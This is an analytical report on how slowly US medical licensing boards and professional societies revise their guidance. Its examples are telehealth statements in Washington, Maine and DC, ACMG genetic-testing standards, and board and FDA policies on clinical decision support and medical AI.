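Unlike most board statements, waivers also had the advantage of ending with the emergency unless someone extended them, so nobody had to remember to withdraw them. As they expired between 2021 and 2023, legislatures passed laws on much of what they had covered. Vermont created a registration and a telehealth license for out-of-state doctors, and other states wrote exceptions for follow-up care into their licensing laws. Many of the permissions lapsed, and in August 2025 the national tracker of licensing exceptions still listed none for follow-up care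 in most states.

### Washington's withdrawn statements

Washington's Uniform Telehealth Act, which the state's medical boards call the Uniform Telemedicine Act, took effect on June 6, 2024. It overtook recent statements on the subject from both boards. The Washington Medical Commission, which licenses MDs, had filed its statement in December 2021, about 30 months earlier, and the board for osteopathic physicians had filed its own in July 2022, about 23 months earlier.

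The commission filed notice withdrawing its statement on December 20, 2024, 197 days after the act took effect. The Washington State Department of Health's *WSR 25-02-056* (2024) explains that statutory law had superseded the policy. The osteopathic board gave the same reason in the Washington State Department of Health's *Rescind Policy Statement OP22-01* (2025), filed on July 30, 2025, 419 days after the act took effect. Neither board published replacement guidance with its notice, but each gave a program manager's email address.

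Both withdrawals came within the two-year limit for a timely update but were slow for such simple documents. Washington's legislature finishes its regular session by March in even-numbered years, so the boards had about three months' warning before the act took effect. They could have posted a one-line notice on June 6 and worked out the details later. The osteopathic board could also have copied the commission's notice in December.

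It is unclear whether the old statements misled anyone in the meantime. Neither board identified a passage that conflicted with the act, and neither reported a complaint. The greatest risk probably concerned licensing, which the act had relaxed for some out-of-state practitioners. An out-of-state doctor who relied on stricter guidance might have turned away a patient she could lawfully treat. The patient would have lost an appointment, but the doctor would not have risked discipline. If the act had imposed a duty that the statements did not mention, a doctor could have broken the law while following the board's advice.

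The best evidence of confusion is the nursing board's reason for moving to withdraw its opinion. Doctors reading the osteopathic board's statement in spring 2025 could have been similarly confused.

### Whether rules fare better

Washington's boards could withdraw their statements with a short memo. A board has to go through formal rule-making to fix an outdated rule, but it has more reason to do so because the rule binds licensees in the meantime. The table compares the Washington texts with rules in Maine and the District of Columbia that later laws affected.

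| Text | Later law | Response | Time since the later law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Medical Commission statement, December 2021 | Act in force June 6, 2024 | Withdrawn December 20, 2024 | 197 days |
| Washington osteopathic board statement, July 2022 | Same act | Withdrawn July 30, 2025 | 419 days |
| Washington nursing board opinion, March 2021 | Same act | Subcommittee recommended withdrawal in May 2025 | About 11 months |
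| Maine medical boards' joint rule, December 2016 | Act in force June 21, 2021 | Comments on revised amendments closed April 29, 2022 | 312 days, with adoption still to come |
| District of Columbia medical board regulation, December 2017 | Act of July 2024 | Board kept the regulation | Nearly two years by July 1, 2026 |

Maine's boards had a harder task than Washington's but were about as quick, probably because the legislature told them to act. Its 2021 law required the licensing boards to adopt telehealth rules that included "standards of practice and appropriate restrictions", so they could not issue a statement instead.

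Maine's two medical boards already had a rule to build on. They had based it partly on the medical board's 2014 guidelines and the national federation's 2014 model policy, so the same material had passed from a model policy to guidelines to a binding rule. According to the Maine Board of Licensure in Medicine's *Notice of Agency Rulemaking Proposal*, the nursing board would join them in a single rule covering more than 42,000 licensees of the three boards. In Washington, three boards dealt with one act separately and on different dates.

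After the first round of comments, the Maine boards made several substantive changes. They recognized audio-only care when it was necessary and met the standard of care, and they specified that care delivered only by email, instant message, fax or mail did not count as telehealth. State law required them to publish these changes for a second round of comments. North Carolina's medical board did not have to do this when it changed its draft telemedicine statement after comments closed in 2023. Maine's procedure took longer, but it gave doctors a chance to object to the changes before they became binding.

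The Maine boards also worded their proposed rule in a way that should make it last. It would require licensees to follow evidence-based telehealth guidelines "to the degree they are available", and the boards acknowledged that specialty organizations had written some. Those organizations can update their guidelines without any action by the boards, whereas Washington's medical commission has to name a specific edition when its rules refer to an outside document. The drawback is that a Maine doctor's duties can change when a private organization revises its advice.

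### The dispute in the District of Columbia

The District's medical board also began with a statement, a 2014 telemedicine policy. It then proposed a regulation in February 2016 and again in July 2017, according to *Get to Know the New D.C. Telemedicine Regulations*. The regulation took effect on December 22, 2017, 22 months after the first proposal. Under it, a doctor who has not met a patient in person "may use real-time telemedicine" to establish a relationship.

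In July 2024 the District of Columbia enacted a law covering telehealth in all the health professions. Its code now defines telehealth to include asynchronous technology, such as photographs and written answers that a doctor reviews later. Under the code's section on *Telehealth*, a practitioner can establish a relationship with a patient through telehealth if it meets the standard of care. The mayor may make rules that add requirements for specific professions, including an initial in-person examination.

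On May 21, 2026, ATA Action (2026), the telemedicine lobby that had challenged North Carolina's prescribing limits, wrote to the medical board and the health department about reports that the board still required live contact with new patients and might have disciplined doctors on that basis. It asked the board to confirm that the 2024 law had replaced the regulation. Its evidence included 2023 testimony to the council by James McKay, who chaired the District's Uniform Law Commission. McKay had said that the regulation was overly restrictive because it allowed only real-time technology, and that the proposed law would also permit technology that is not real-time.

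The board disagreed, according to a letter that ATA Action sent to the District's attorney general on July 1, 2026. The board wrote that the regulation was valid because it did not conflict with the statute, and that the health department did not need to reissue such regulations because it had the power to issue them before the new law. ATA Action answered that it had never questioned the department's earlier power, but objected that a regulation cannot survive a later statute that contradicts it.

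ATA Action has good evidence of what the law's supporters wanted, but the text partly supports the board. The law allows a telehealth service only if it is "not otherwise prohibited by law or regulation", and the 2017 regulation was in force when the council wrote those words. ATA Action did not address that condition in either letter. It also argued that the council had added the mayor's rule-making power to meet veterinarians' concerns. But ATA Action (2024) had asked the council in March 2024 to limit the power to veterinary care, and the enacted wording covers any health profession. In ATA Action's favor, the mayor's power to issue "additional requirements" reads more naturally as a power over future rules than as approval of an old one.

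The regulation's wording may offer a simpler way to resolve the case. Both sides treat the regulation as requiring real-time contact, but under its wording the doctor "may" use it. According to the law firm Foley, the board used "shall" in its first draft and changed the word in its second. If the regulation only permits real-time contact, it does not prohibit asynchronous care and there is no conflict. The board could answer that permitting one method for new patients implies that the others are prohibited. ATA Action called the passage a mandate in both letters, perhaps because its account of what the council meant to override depends on that reading.

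A court might defer to the board's interpretation, but only if the interpretation is consistent and longstanding, within the agency's expertise, and the product of thorough and formal consideration, according to the DC Board of Medicine's *Board of Medicine Open Session Minutes* (2025). The health department's 2020 memo is some evidence of consistency, although it does not state that real-time contact was the only option. The board's reply to ATA Action, as quoted, is brief and would be weak evidence of thorough consideration.

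The number of doctors affected by the dispute is unknown. ATA Action referred to recent disciplinary actions but identified no doctor or case. It also reported that some members were reluctant to treat District patients without a District license, even where the 2024 law allows it. The law lets an out-of-state practitioner continue treating an existing patient who is visiting the District, or one who lives there for up to 120 days. ATA Action says the regulation is narrower.

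The council could have prevented the dispute by repealing the regulation by number when it passed the law. Instead, a doctor who relies on the statute risks discipline and may have to go to court to find out whether she was right. A doctor in Washington who ignored an outdated statement took much less risk.

The board considered the objection and decided to keep the text, so it has not neglected its regulation. If a court agrees with ATA Action, however, the revision lag will count from July 2024, and the lag was just short of the two-year limit when ATA Action wrote to the attorney general.

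## Genetic testing and the guidance of professional societies

Medical boards seem to have written very little about genetic testing, though they have spent more than a decade revising and defending what they wrote about telemedicine. The newest entries in FSMB's *Public Policy Compendium*, dated April 2024 to May 2026, include texts on AI, opioids, prescribing and doctors who return to practice after a break, but none has a label that mentions genetics. Neither of the two statements the Texas nursing board has added since January 2015 concerns genetics.

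The count is zero in both places, but the search was narrow. It left out the federation's 39 older policies, and a board could have addressed genetic tests in a newsletter, a statement on another subject or an advisory opinion to a nurse. Neither body has recently issued a separate text on genetics, though some other board may have.

### Who regulated genetic testing instead

Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), federal regulators require laboratories that test patients' samples to be certified, and inspectors check their staff, equipment and procedures. Certification covers whether a laboratory can detect a variant reliably, but not whether knowing about the variant helps the patient.

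The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates tests as medical devices. In November 2013 it told 23andMe, the best-known company selling genetic tests to the public, to stop marketing its health reports. From 2015 it gradually allowed some of them back.

Professional societies wrote most of the guidance for clinicians. The most active has been the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), a society of specialist doctors and laboratory directors with 1,890 members in 2015. It has issued statements on consumer tests, on which findings unrelated to the reason for a test a laboratory should report, and on how to decide whether a genetic variant causes disease.

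State legislatures added a license for genetic counselors, who help patients decide whether to have a test and understand the result. Here the states did look closely at genetics, but they decided who could give advice and left its content to the profession.

### How Virginia weighed a license for genetic counselors

The Virginia Board of Health Professions' *Study into the Need to Regulate Genetic Counselors* (2011) is a careful example of how a state decided whether to regulate the profession. The board advises the governor and legislature on which health occupations to regulate, but does not license anyone itself. It took up the question in 2010 after the state's genetic counselors' association asked it to.

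The board applied seven criteria it uses for every occupation. It asked whether unregulated practice could harm patients, whether the work needed special training and independent judgment, and whether it was distinct from what other licensed professions did. It also asked whether the benefits justified reducing the supply of practitioners, and whether anything short of regulation would protect the public. If the answers favored regulation, the board had to recommend the least restrictive kind that would work.

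The board found numerous reports of patients harmed by poor genetic counseling, but in these cases licensed practitioners had given the counseling or had failed to refer the patient to a counselor. It described evidence of harm from unlicensed counselors as "limited or tenuous". The case for a license therefore rested on the potential for harm, since patients relied on counselors' advice when deciding about preventive surgery or ending a pregnancy, and the number of tests was growing quickly.

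The shortage of genetic counselors was a reason for caution. Virginia had about 60, of whom about 48 saw patients, while a 2004 analysis had estimated that the state needed at least 106. Accredited programs nationwide produced only about 225 graduates a year and turned away about 70% of applicants.

The board still recommended a license, with an advisory committee of counselors under the state's Board of Medicine. In recommending it, the board cited other states' practice and the risks inherent in the work. Thirteen states regulated genetic counselors at the time, ten of them with a full license. Virginia's legislature passed a licensing law in 2014.

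The recommendation does not follow very well from the findings. If most of the known harm came from doctors who lacked training in genetics, licensing counselors would help only when those doctors referred patients to them. A Board of Medicine statement on when to refer would have addressed the problem more directly and cost much less, but the study did not recommend one. The board also acknowledged that licensing counselors might have little effect on testing companies, and noted that a company that practiced medicine without a licensed practitioner was already breaking the law.

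### Tests sold directly to consumers

ACMG's first position on consumer tests was close to a ban. ACMG (2004) held that testing should reach the public "only through the services of an appropriately qualified health care professional", who would order and interpret the test and counsel the patient before and after. The college called ordering a test by telephone or internet "potentially harmful", because people might choose the wrong test, misread the result or miss out on follow-up care.

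The American Society of Human Genetics presented the issue as more evenly balanced and set out the arguments on each side (ASHG, 2007). Supporters of selling tests directly to consumers pointed to easier access, more consumer control and greater privacy. Critics feared that people would choose tests without advice, use laboratories of doubtful quality and believe unproven claims.

ACMG issued a new version electronically in 2008 but has since retired it and supplies it only on request. Its board approved the next version, ACMG (2016), in August 2015. In that version, ACMG accepted that companies would sell tests directly to consumers, and it set minimum requirements for those tests. A genetics expert "should be available" to help the consumer decide whether to take a test and understand the result. ACMG also said that companies should use an accredited laboratory, explain what the test cannot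 show, cite the evidence behind it, and disclose whether they will sell the data.

ACMG had moved from requiring a professional to order the test to requiring that an expert be available, but it still wanted a knowledgeable professional "involved in the process of ordering" any test with medical implications. It also became stricter about results. In 2004 any suitably qualified health professional could interpret them, whereas the 2016 version called for a board-certified genetics professional to interpret and deliver them. A company could meet the availability requirement with a telephone line, but it would need a specialist to interpret and deliver every customer's results, and in 2011 Virginia had only about 48 counselors seeing patients. ACMG's (2015) press release about the revision stressed the availability requirement, which was easier to meet.

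The 2008 text is not publicly available, so readers cannot tell which revision dropped the requirement that a professional order every test. The North Carolina Medical Board's changes to its wording on remote prescribing are much easier to trace.

The 2016 version was probably late. ACMG said the rapid growth of consumer testing had prompted it, and that growth was already obvious in June 2011, when the Virginia study described a 23andMe test that cost $499 and covered risk factors for 91 diseases. ACMG's board approved the new text 50 months later, so it missed the two-year limit for a timely update by a wide margin unless the 2008 version already covered such tests. The privacy requirements still look sound. The Virginia study had doubted whether start-ups could protect genetic data over the long term, and 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025.

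The FDA allowed 23andMe to sell a test for three BRCA gene variants that raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The next day, the college repeated in a press release that professionals should help people choose tests and interpret the results (ACMG, 2018). It seems not to have revised the statement since 2015.

Other societies take different positions on consumer genetic tests. The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, took a position close to ACMG's 2004 view. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that it discourages consumer medical tests and wants testing to take place within a doctor-patient relationship. The American Medical Association's *Direct-to-consumer genetic testing* encourages patients to take tests under the guidance of a doctor or genetic counselor. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing* warns that testing companies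 may fall outside health privacy law and may claim to own the samples.

British medical and pharmacy bodies issued a joint statement in September 2025 with a review date of 2028 (British Society for Genetic Medicine, *Direct-to-consumer genomic testing*, 2025). ACMG's consumer statement has no review date.

### The list of secondary findings

A laboratory that sequences a patient's whole genome, or the exome (the part that codes for proteins), can find much more than the doctor asked about. For example, a laboratory looking for the cause of a child's seizures may find a variant that greatly raises the risk of colon cancer. Geneticists call this a secondary finding.

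In March 2013 ACMG recommended that laboratories look for variants in 56 genes whenever they sequenced a patient, and report what they found. It chose genes for conditions that doctors could do something about. Patients could refuse sequencing, but they could not have it and decline these results. *Identification of Medically Actionable Secondary Findings in the 1000 Genomes* describes the "heated debate" that followed. Critics defended the patient's right to choose and pointed out that nobody knew how often these variants caused disease in people without a family history, so reporting them might lead to needless worry and procedures. In 2014 ACMG let patients opt out, which more than 80% of members who answered its survey had supported.

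The college has revised the list five times since 2013. *Secondary Findings from Exome Sequencing of a Greek Cohort* gives the gene counts up to version 3.2, and version 3.3 contains 84 genes.

| Version | Published | Months since the previous version | Genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list | March 2013 | – | 56 |
| 2.0 | November 2016 | 44 | 59 |
| 3.0 | May 2021 | 54 | 73 |
| 3.1 | June 2022 | 13 | 78 |
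| 3.2 | June 2023 | 12 | 81 |
| 3.3 | June 2025 | 24 | 84 |

When it released version 3.0, ACMG (2021) promised to update the list every year, aiming for publication each January. The average gap between versions fell from 49 months for the two before the promise to about 16 for the three after it. But none of the later versions came out in January, and the third, version 3.3, took two years. ACMG (2025) nevertheless presented version 3.3 as part of an "ongoing commitment to annual updates". No newer version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, 17 months later.

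The promise cannot fully explain the shorter gaps. The group that wrote the first list had already called for updates at least once a year, and its successor repeated the goal in 2016, shortly before the longest gap. By 2021 the college also had a published procedure for nominating genes and a standing group to review them, which probably did more to shorten the gaps than the stated goal did.

Lee, Abul-Husn and colleagues (2025) report in *ACMG SF v3.3 list for reporting of secondary findings* that the working group for version 3.3 met at least monthly from March 2023 to July 2024. It sent its proposal to the college's board in October 2024. The board approved it in February 2025, and the journal published it online in June. Publication came 11 months after the review period ended, so a yearly cycle would have left the group about a month to consider the evidence, unless it had started on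 the next version before finishing the last.

The group records its reasons, including those for leaving a gene out. One of the three additions in 2025 was ABCD1, variants in which can cause a brain disease that often begins in childhood and responds to treatment only in its early stages. The group had rejected ABCD1 for version 3.0, partly because newborn screening already covered the disease. It changed its mind because some states did not screen for the disease and screening had begun only in late 2013, too late for older children and adults. It also noted that it might remove the gene when more people had access to screening. The group reconsidered RUNX1, which is linked to blood cancers, in the same round and declined it again.

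The college removes genes less often than it adds them. It took one gene, MYLK, off the list in 2016, and the additions since then account exactly for the growth from 59 genes to 84, so none has been removed since. The group received no nominations for removal for version 3.3. Like the nursing boards that wait for a nurse to ask, it depends largely on someone raising a doubt about a gene, and people are more likely to campaign to add a gene they study than to remove one they do not.

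Laboratories can also take months to adopt a new version. Baylor Genetics' *Updates to Reporting of the American College of Medical Genetics & Genomics* announced that the company would check the three new genes from January 12, 2026, almost seven months after the new version was published. When it analyzed patients' genomes the previous fall, it would not have checked ABCD1, one of the three. In June 2026 a federal reference page, NCBI's *ACMG Recommendations for Reporting of Secondary Findings*, still listed version 3.2 as the most recent.

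Bodies outside the United States have set their own policies on secondary findings. *Reporting practices for secondary findings among ERN GENTURIS member institutions* found that European centers often refer to the ACMG list but do not all adopt it. A French society and Genomics England have their own lists. The European Society of Human Genetics and the Canadian College of Medical Genetics oppose routine searching for secondary findings.

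### The standard for classifying variants

ACMG has been much slower to replace its standard for deciding whether a variant causes disease. It published the standard in 2015 with the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). Laboratories use 28 criteria to sort each variant into one of five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain, likely benign or benign. A woman may use the result to decide whether to have her ovaries removed.

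Researchers later turned the criteria into a points system. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues adopt this system for the replacement. Supporting evidence that a variant causes disease earns one point, moderate evidence two, strong evidence four and very strong evidence eight. Evidence against subtracts points. Each point multiplies the odds that the variant causes disease by about 2.08, so strong evidence multiplies them by 18.7 and very strong evidence by 350. A variant needs six points to count as likely pathogenic and ten to count as pathogenic.

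A variant is usually assumed to start with a 10% chance of causing disease. Two pieces of moderate evidence and one of supporting evidence give five points, which raises the chance to about 81% but leaves the variant classified as uncertain. One more point raises the chance to about 90% and changes the classification to likely pathogenic, so small disagreements about the evidence can change what a patient is told.

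*Specification of frequency criteria for secondary findings genes* describes studies finding that laboratories classified the same variants differently under the 2015 criteria. ClinGen, a federally funded project that evaluates genes and variants, has since issued supplementary guidance, some of it for individual genes. Britain's association for genomic scientists publishes its own guidance on using the criteria. Its 2024 edition (ACGS, 2024) replaced one from 2020 and added a log of the changes.

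Specialists know where to find the corrections to the 2015 text, but a laboratory that read only that text would now make mistakes. One of the 2015 criteria, PP5, gave credit when a reputable source had already called a variant pathogenic, even if the laboratory could not see the evidence. Laner (2026), in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, told geneticists that PP5 was no longer valid and showed examples of classifications that still relied on it. In another example, a laboratory or its software had labeled a variant likely pathogenic when, by Laner's count, it had earned only two points, too few for that label.

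The replacement, version 4.0, should bring the corrections together and clarify how laboratories combine criteria. Its drafters also plan what Laner's slides call a "mechanism for ongoing updates", which the 2015 standard lacked. In the pilot study by Biesecker and colleagues, curators at expert laboratories applied the draft to 30 variants, with about 26 classifications for each. For 28 of the variants, more than 90% of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was on the pathogenic side, on the benign side or uncertain. Agreement would probably be lower in ordinary work, because the organizers gave every curator the same evidence, and laboratories' classifications differ partly because their access to evidence does.

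The pilot also found a problem that the drafters could fix before publication. For four variants, more than a fifth of the curators disagreed with the draft's classification. Three of the four had become likely benign because of a single point, and for two of those three, 42% of the curators disagreed.

The drafters expected to open another pilot to all laboratories in March 2026. In June, ClinGen's *SVCv4 Pilot Calculator* was still labeled a draft and unsuitable for clinical use. In August, ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, the format for exchanging results between computers, was still not final. By then the 2015 standard had been in force for 11 years, more than twice the longest gap between versions of the gene list.

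The two texts are hard to compare directly because the college can add a gene to the list without affecting the others, while a change to the scoring could reclassify thousands of variants at once, including some that patients have already acted on. Testing such a change first is sensible, but eleven years is still a long time for a text that people use every day, and a limited revision could have removed PP5 much earlier.

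### What a society can and cannot do

A professional society can issue a statement with only its own board's approval. No statute requires it to publish a draft, take comments or show that it has authority over the subject. It can also call on specialists whom a medical board, with its volunteer members from many fields, would struggle to find.

Professional societies can revise their guidance quickly, but they do not always do so. The nursing profession's standards for genetics, which describe what genetics nurses do and how well they should do it, date from 1998 and were revised in 2006, 2016 and 2025. Those gaps of eight, ten and nine years are about as long as the gaps between the medical federation's telemedicine texts.

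Societies cannot discipline anyone for ignoring their advice. Lee and colleagues describe following the 2025 list as "completely voluntary". In its 2004 statement, the college said only that it "may be prudent" to note in the patient's record the reason for departing from its advice. Laboratories adopt the list because doctors expect it and competitors offer it. A society has even less influence over a consumer company that doesn't employ its members.

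ACMG guidance gains legal force only when someone else uses it. In a disciplinary hearing or malpractice suit, an expert witness may cite an ACMG statement as evidence of the standard of care, and the board or jury decides how much weight it deserves. The college's newer disclaimers help with this by advising clinicians to note a statement's date and consider information that has appeared since. Few licensing boards warn readers so plainly that their guidance may be out of date.

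Professional societies can benefit from their own guidance. For example, ACMG's requirement that board-certified genetics professionals interpret consumer test results creates work for its members. That does not make the requirement wrong. Licensing boards have the same conflict of interest to a lesser degree, because they usually have at least some public members who can question such a proposal, and they answer to the state.

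### Neglect or reliance on the standard of care

On the more favorable of two readings, the boards were silent on genetic testing because they had no need to write anything. Boards can already discipline a doctor who falls below the standard of care by ordering the wrong test, misreading a result or failing to refer a patient, even without a statement on the subject. Genetics also never produced the conflict that forced boards to write about telemedicine, where older rules appeared to forbid what doctors wanted to do. A board that had copied the first gene list into a statement in 2013 would have needed to revise it within a year, when the college allowed patients to opt out, and five more times after that.

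The less favorable reading starts from Virginia's finding that licensed practitioners had caused most of the known harm. Many doctors had little training in genetics, and the professional societies disagreed. A family doctor whose patient brings in a consumer test result can find one society that discourages such tests and another that accepts them under certain conditions. Neither can tell the doctor how the board would judge a decision to ignore the result. The societies also cannot settle whether a doctor has a duty to contact former patients when a laboratory reclassifies a variant, or what duties the doctor has to relatives who may carry it.

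The boards' silence does not by itself show neglect, and they had no set date for reviewing the issue. Virginia comes closest to neglect, because the state learned from the 2011 study that doctors were part of the problem. But the advisory body did decide to recommend a license for counselors, and there is no evidence that the Board of Medicine considered guidance for doctors and then dropped it.

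It was reasonable for boards to leave technical questions, such as which genes to report and how to classify a variant, to the professional societies, because boards could not have matched their expertise. The case for deferring is weaker on the duties of ordinary doctors, which are the boards' own subject. A short board statement on referral and consumer test results would have needed little revision. The case for such a statement would be stronger if complaint records showed that patients were still being harmed, but boards rarely publish complaints by type of test, so it is unclear how often the general standard has been enough.

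## Clinical decision support and medical AI

Medical boards left genetic testing mostly to professional societies, and for years they wrote almost as little about clinical decision support. They had little reason to write more, because a doctor who followed bad advice from a computer was responsible for the result under the general standard of care, as she would have been for relying on an outdated textbook. But this approach works only if a clinician decides whether to act on the software's advice. In January 2026 Utah began testing a chatbot that renews prescriptions, and in the last phase of the test doctors would check only a random sample of its decisions.

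### Before 2024

FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) reports that inadequate medical records were the basis for 6% of all board disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019. Those cases presumably concerned what doctors had written, not what software had told them. It is hard to find statements from these years by pharmacy or nursing boards specifically about alert software, such as drug interaction warnings, though a board may have covered alerts in a newsletter or in an answer to one nurse.

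The federation traces its work on AI to November 2019, when it held a symposium with the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. A taskforce then concluded that AI was best seen as a tool for medical practice, and that the first guidance should cover the duties of doctors who choose to use it. The federation adopted such guidance in April 2024.

The North Carolina Medical Board had addressed AI seven months earlier, in a single sentence at the end of the telemedicine statement it rewrote in September 2023. Under that sentence, licensees who use AI tools in telemedicine should understand that accepting a suggested diagnosis or treatment is at their discretion. They should also know the tool's limits, including possible bias against groups that its developers did not adequately represent in testing. The guidance does not cover a doctor who uses the same tool with the patient in the room. The board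 still had the same wording in May 2026.

### Which software the FDA regulates

Boards could ignore the software itself partly because it was the FDA's job to decide which programs needed federal review before sale. Congress narrowed that job in the 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on December 13, 2016, which removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, set out the four conditions that exempt software has to meet:

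1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, about a patient's care.
4. It tells her enough about the basis for a recommendation that she does not have to rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition, like the boards' silence, rests on the assumption that someone qualified will check. The conditions are also vague, and the FDA has interpreted them four times in guidance that, like a board's statement, is not binding.

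| Version | Months since the previous step | Main position |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, December 2017 | 12 (since the act) | Covers software for patients as well as clinicians. Takes a strict view of how far a clinician must be able to check a recommendation |
| Second draft, September 2019 | 21 | Relaxes that view. Adds a policy based on risk for software that remains a device |
| Final, September 2022 | 36 | Narrows the exemption. Treats software as a device if it gives a single specific answer, a risk score for a disease, or support for time-critical decisions |
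| Revised, January 2026 | 40 | Leaves single answers outside the exemption, but the FDA will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate. Extends the same leniency to some risk scores |

At first, the FDA changed course in response to comments. It announced its original draft in *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), and critics objected to the requirement that a clinician be able to reach the same recommendation herself, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software*. The agency responded to comments with a risk-based policy, which it announced in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019).

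Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* explains how the 2022 version then went the other way. In February 2023 the CDS Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA to rescind the guidance because it departed so far from the public draft. Ten months later, ATA Action made nearly the same complaint to North Carolina's medical board, which corrected its wording in about 100 days. The FDA took 23 months to refuse the petition. A year later, it loosened some of the positions it had defended, the National Law Review reported.

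The FDA made the 2026 changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for revisions of this size. Their example is a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA now lets companies offer that program without review. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would need review first, and it is unclear at what time frame between those two the requirement begins. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) plays down the change, noting that the agency kept many existing policies. Both accounts are fair, because the FDA barely altered its reading of the statute but will let more products reach clinics without review. It can also require review of those products later without reinterpreting the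 law.

The FDA's commissioner presented the revised guidance as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the document does not mention AI. When the FDA stops reviewing a heart-risk program, a doctor may use it before anyone independent has tested it, and the board can judge only what the doctor did with the result.

### The federation's 2024 policy

The federation adopted its AI policy 17 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was quick for the federation. Its Ethics and Professionalism Committee based the policy on seven principles, covering transparency, education, accountability, equity, privacy, oversight and continual review. The committee argued that rules for specific uses of AI would fail because regulators could not keep pace, and that boards should rely instead on ethical principles doctors already know. North Carolina's board had refused, for much the same reason, to list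 which treatments were suitable for telemedicine.

Under the FSMB text, the doctor is "ultimately responsible" for the AI she uses and accountable for any harm, because boards regulate doctors rather than tools. The closer a tool comes to practicing medicine, the more closely a board should look at how she used it.

The committee also said that a doctor who follows a tool's recommendation should be able to give her reasons, and that following it without reasons may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she rejects it, she should record why. If the tool is a "black box" whose workings nobody can trace, she should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its answer. In summary, the committee said that a doctor who does not apply her own judgment to "any output" of an AI tool breaches her professional duties.

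"Any output" is a broad term. An alert system may interrupt a doctor dozens of times a day, and under the policy she may not ignore a result and must document how she used or will use it. Few doctors could do that for every alert. A board probably would not pursue a doctor for dismissing a pop-up, but the policy's wording would allow it.

The assumption that a doctor sees each output was already incomplete in April 2024, because the FDA had cleared the first autonomous AI device, IDx-DR, in April 2018. That date comes from *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026), in which Brad Sherman, a lawyer at the federation, gave his personal views at a conference. The committee expected greater autonomy and mentioned it twice. It advised boards to examine how their states define the practice of medicine, so that they could keep oversight of those who provide care, "human or otherwise".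 But it did not say who is responsible for a decision that no doctor reviewed. It recommended a dedicated team to keep AI guidance current but set no date for reviewing its own text.

### New Mexico's policy and its revision

The New Mexico Medical Board adopted its one-page *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024), dated November 8, about half a year after the federation's vote. Several passages repeat the federation's wording, with "practitioners" in place of "physicians". The board also told licensees to guard against complacency.

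The New Mexico Medical Board's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024) replaced an earlier page on August 21, 2025, nine months after that page appeared. The new version runs to four pages, shows both dates, and adds definitions, a scope and a list of references.

| Subject | November 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What licensees must know | Enough to explain a tool's capabilities and limits, judge its outputs and guard against bias | "A basic understanding" of AI, and awareness of its limits and biases |
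| What patients must hear | Licensees must be transparent about AI | Licensees must tell patients when they use AI, what it does, how uncertain it is, and who makes the final decision |
| Federal status of the tool | No mention | The tool must have FDA authorization, count as decision support, or disclose its purpose, limits, training data and known biases |
| Discipline | The board will hold licensees responsible for their care | Violations may bring letters of concern, fines, retraining, suspension or loss of a license |

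The board became more specific about patients and discipline while requiring less knowledge from doctors themselves. The federal test is easy to pass because a tool needs to meet only one of the three conditions, and a company can meet the third by publishing a disclosure. Even a tool without FDA clearance is acceptable if the doctor meets the usual standard of care. The second condition also depends partly on FDA policy, which the agency changed less than five months after the board's vote. New Mexico's text may therefore now cover slightly different products without any decision by the board, which is a small case of drift.

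The passage on discipline is riskier. New Mexico's board wrote that "violations of this policy" may lead to action under the state's medical practice act, whereas North Carolina's board says that its statements interpret existing duties. A doctor facing a fine could object that a policy statement can't be violated. Texas court decisions on letters and unwritten policies show how such an objection can succeed, at least in a state with a similar definition of a rule. The New Mexico board's promise to judge each use of AI case by case would help its defense.

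The board revised its guidance quickly but kept the assumption it took from the federation. Under the 2025 text, AI "shall be considered a decision-support tool", and the board did not address software that acts without a clinician.

### How many boards have acted

Nobody seems to have published a count of boards with AI statements. The nearest figure comes from a review, reported in Sherman's talk of August 2026, of public minutes from 63 medical and osteopathic boards going back to mid-2021. It found that 24 of the boards (38%) had put AI on an agenda since 2023. The number with a statement is probably much smaller, since Sherman described most boards as still at the stage of awareness.

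Boards that take up AI do so in different ways. New Mexico has a standing AI subcommittee, and West Virginia set up a temporary committee. North Dakota bought an AI tool to help with its own investigations, which is not guidance for doctors. The Washington Medical Commission was drafting a policy that only humans can hold a license.

There is no comparable count for nursing or pharmacy. The Texas nursing board has a position statement on AI, and the national nursing model adopted in August 2026 has an article on emerging technologies, but two examples don't show how common such texts are.

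### Software that acts without a clinician

Sherman divides AI tools by how far the human is from the decision. Administrative tools schedule visits or draft notes. Decision-support tools propose something and a person decides. Autonomous tools order, adjust or renew without a human reviewing each step, and Sherman writes that at that point "the existing analysis starts to strain."

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which adjusts a patient's insulin between visits, orders laboratory tests and checks on the patient, within limits that a clinician sets. The clinician applies her judgment once, when she chooses the limits, and not to each dose. Under the federation's sentence about "any output", she would be in breach every time the dose changed, though few doctors would think she had done anything wrong. To judge her fairly, a board would have to ask whether she chose sensible limits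 and monitored the results, but the 2024 policy includes no such test.

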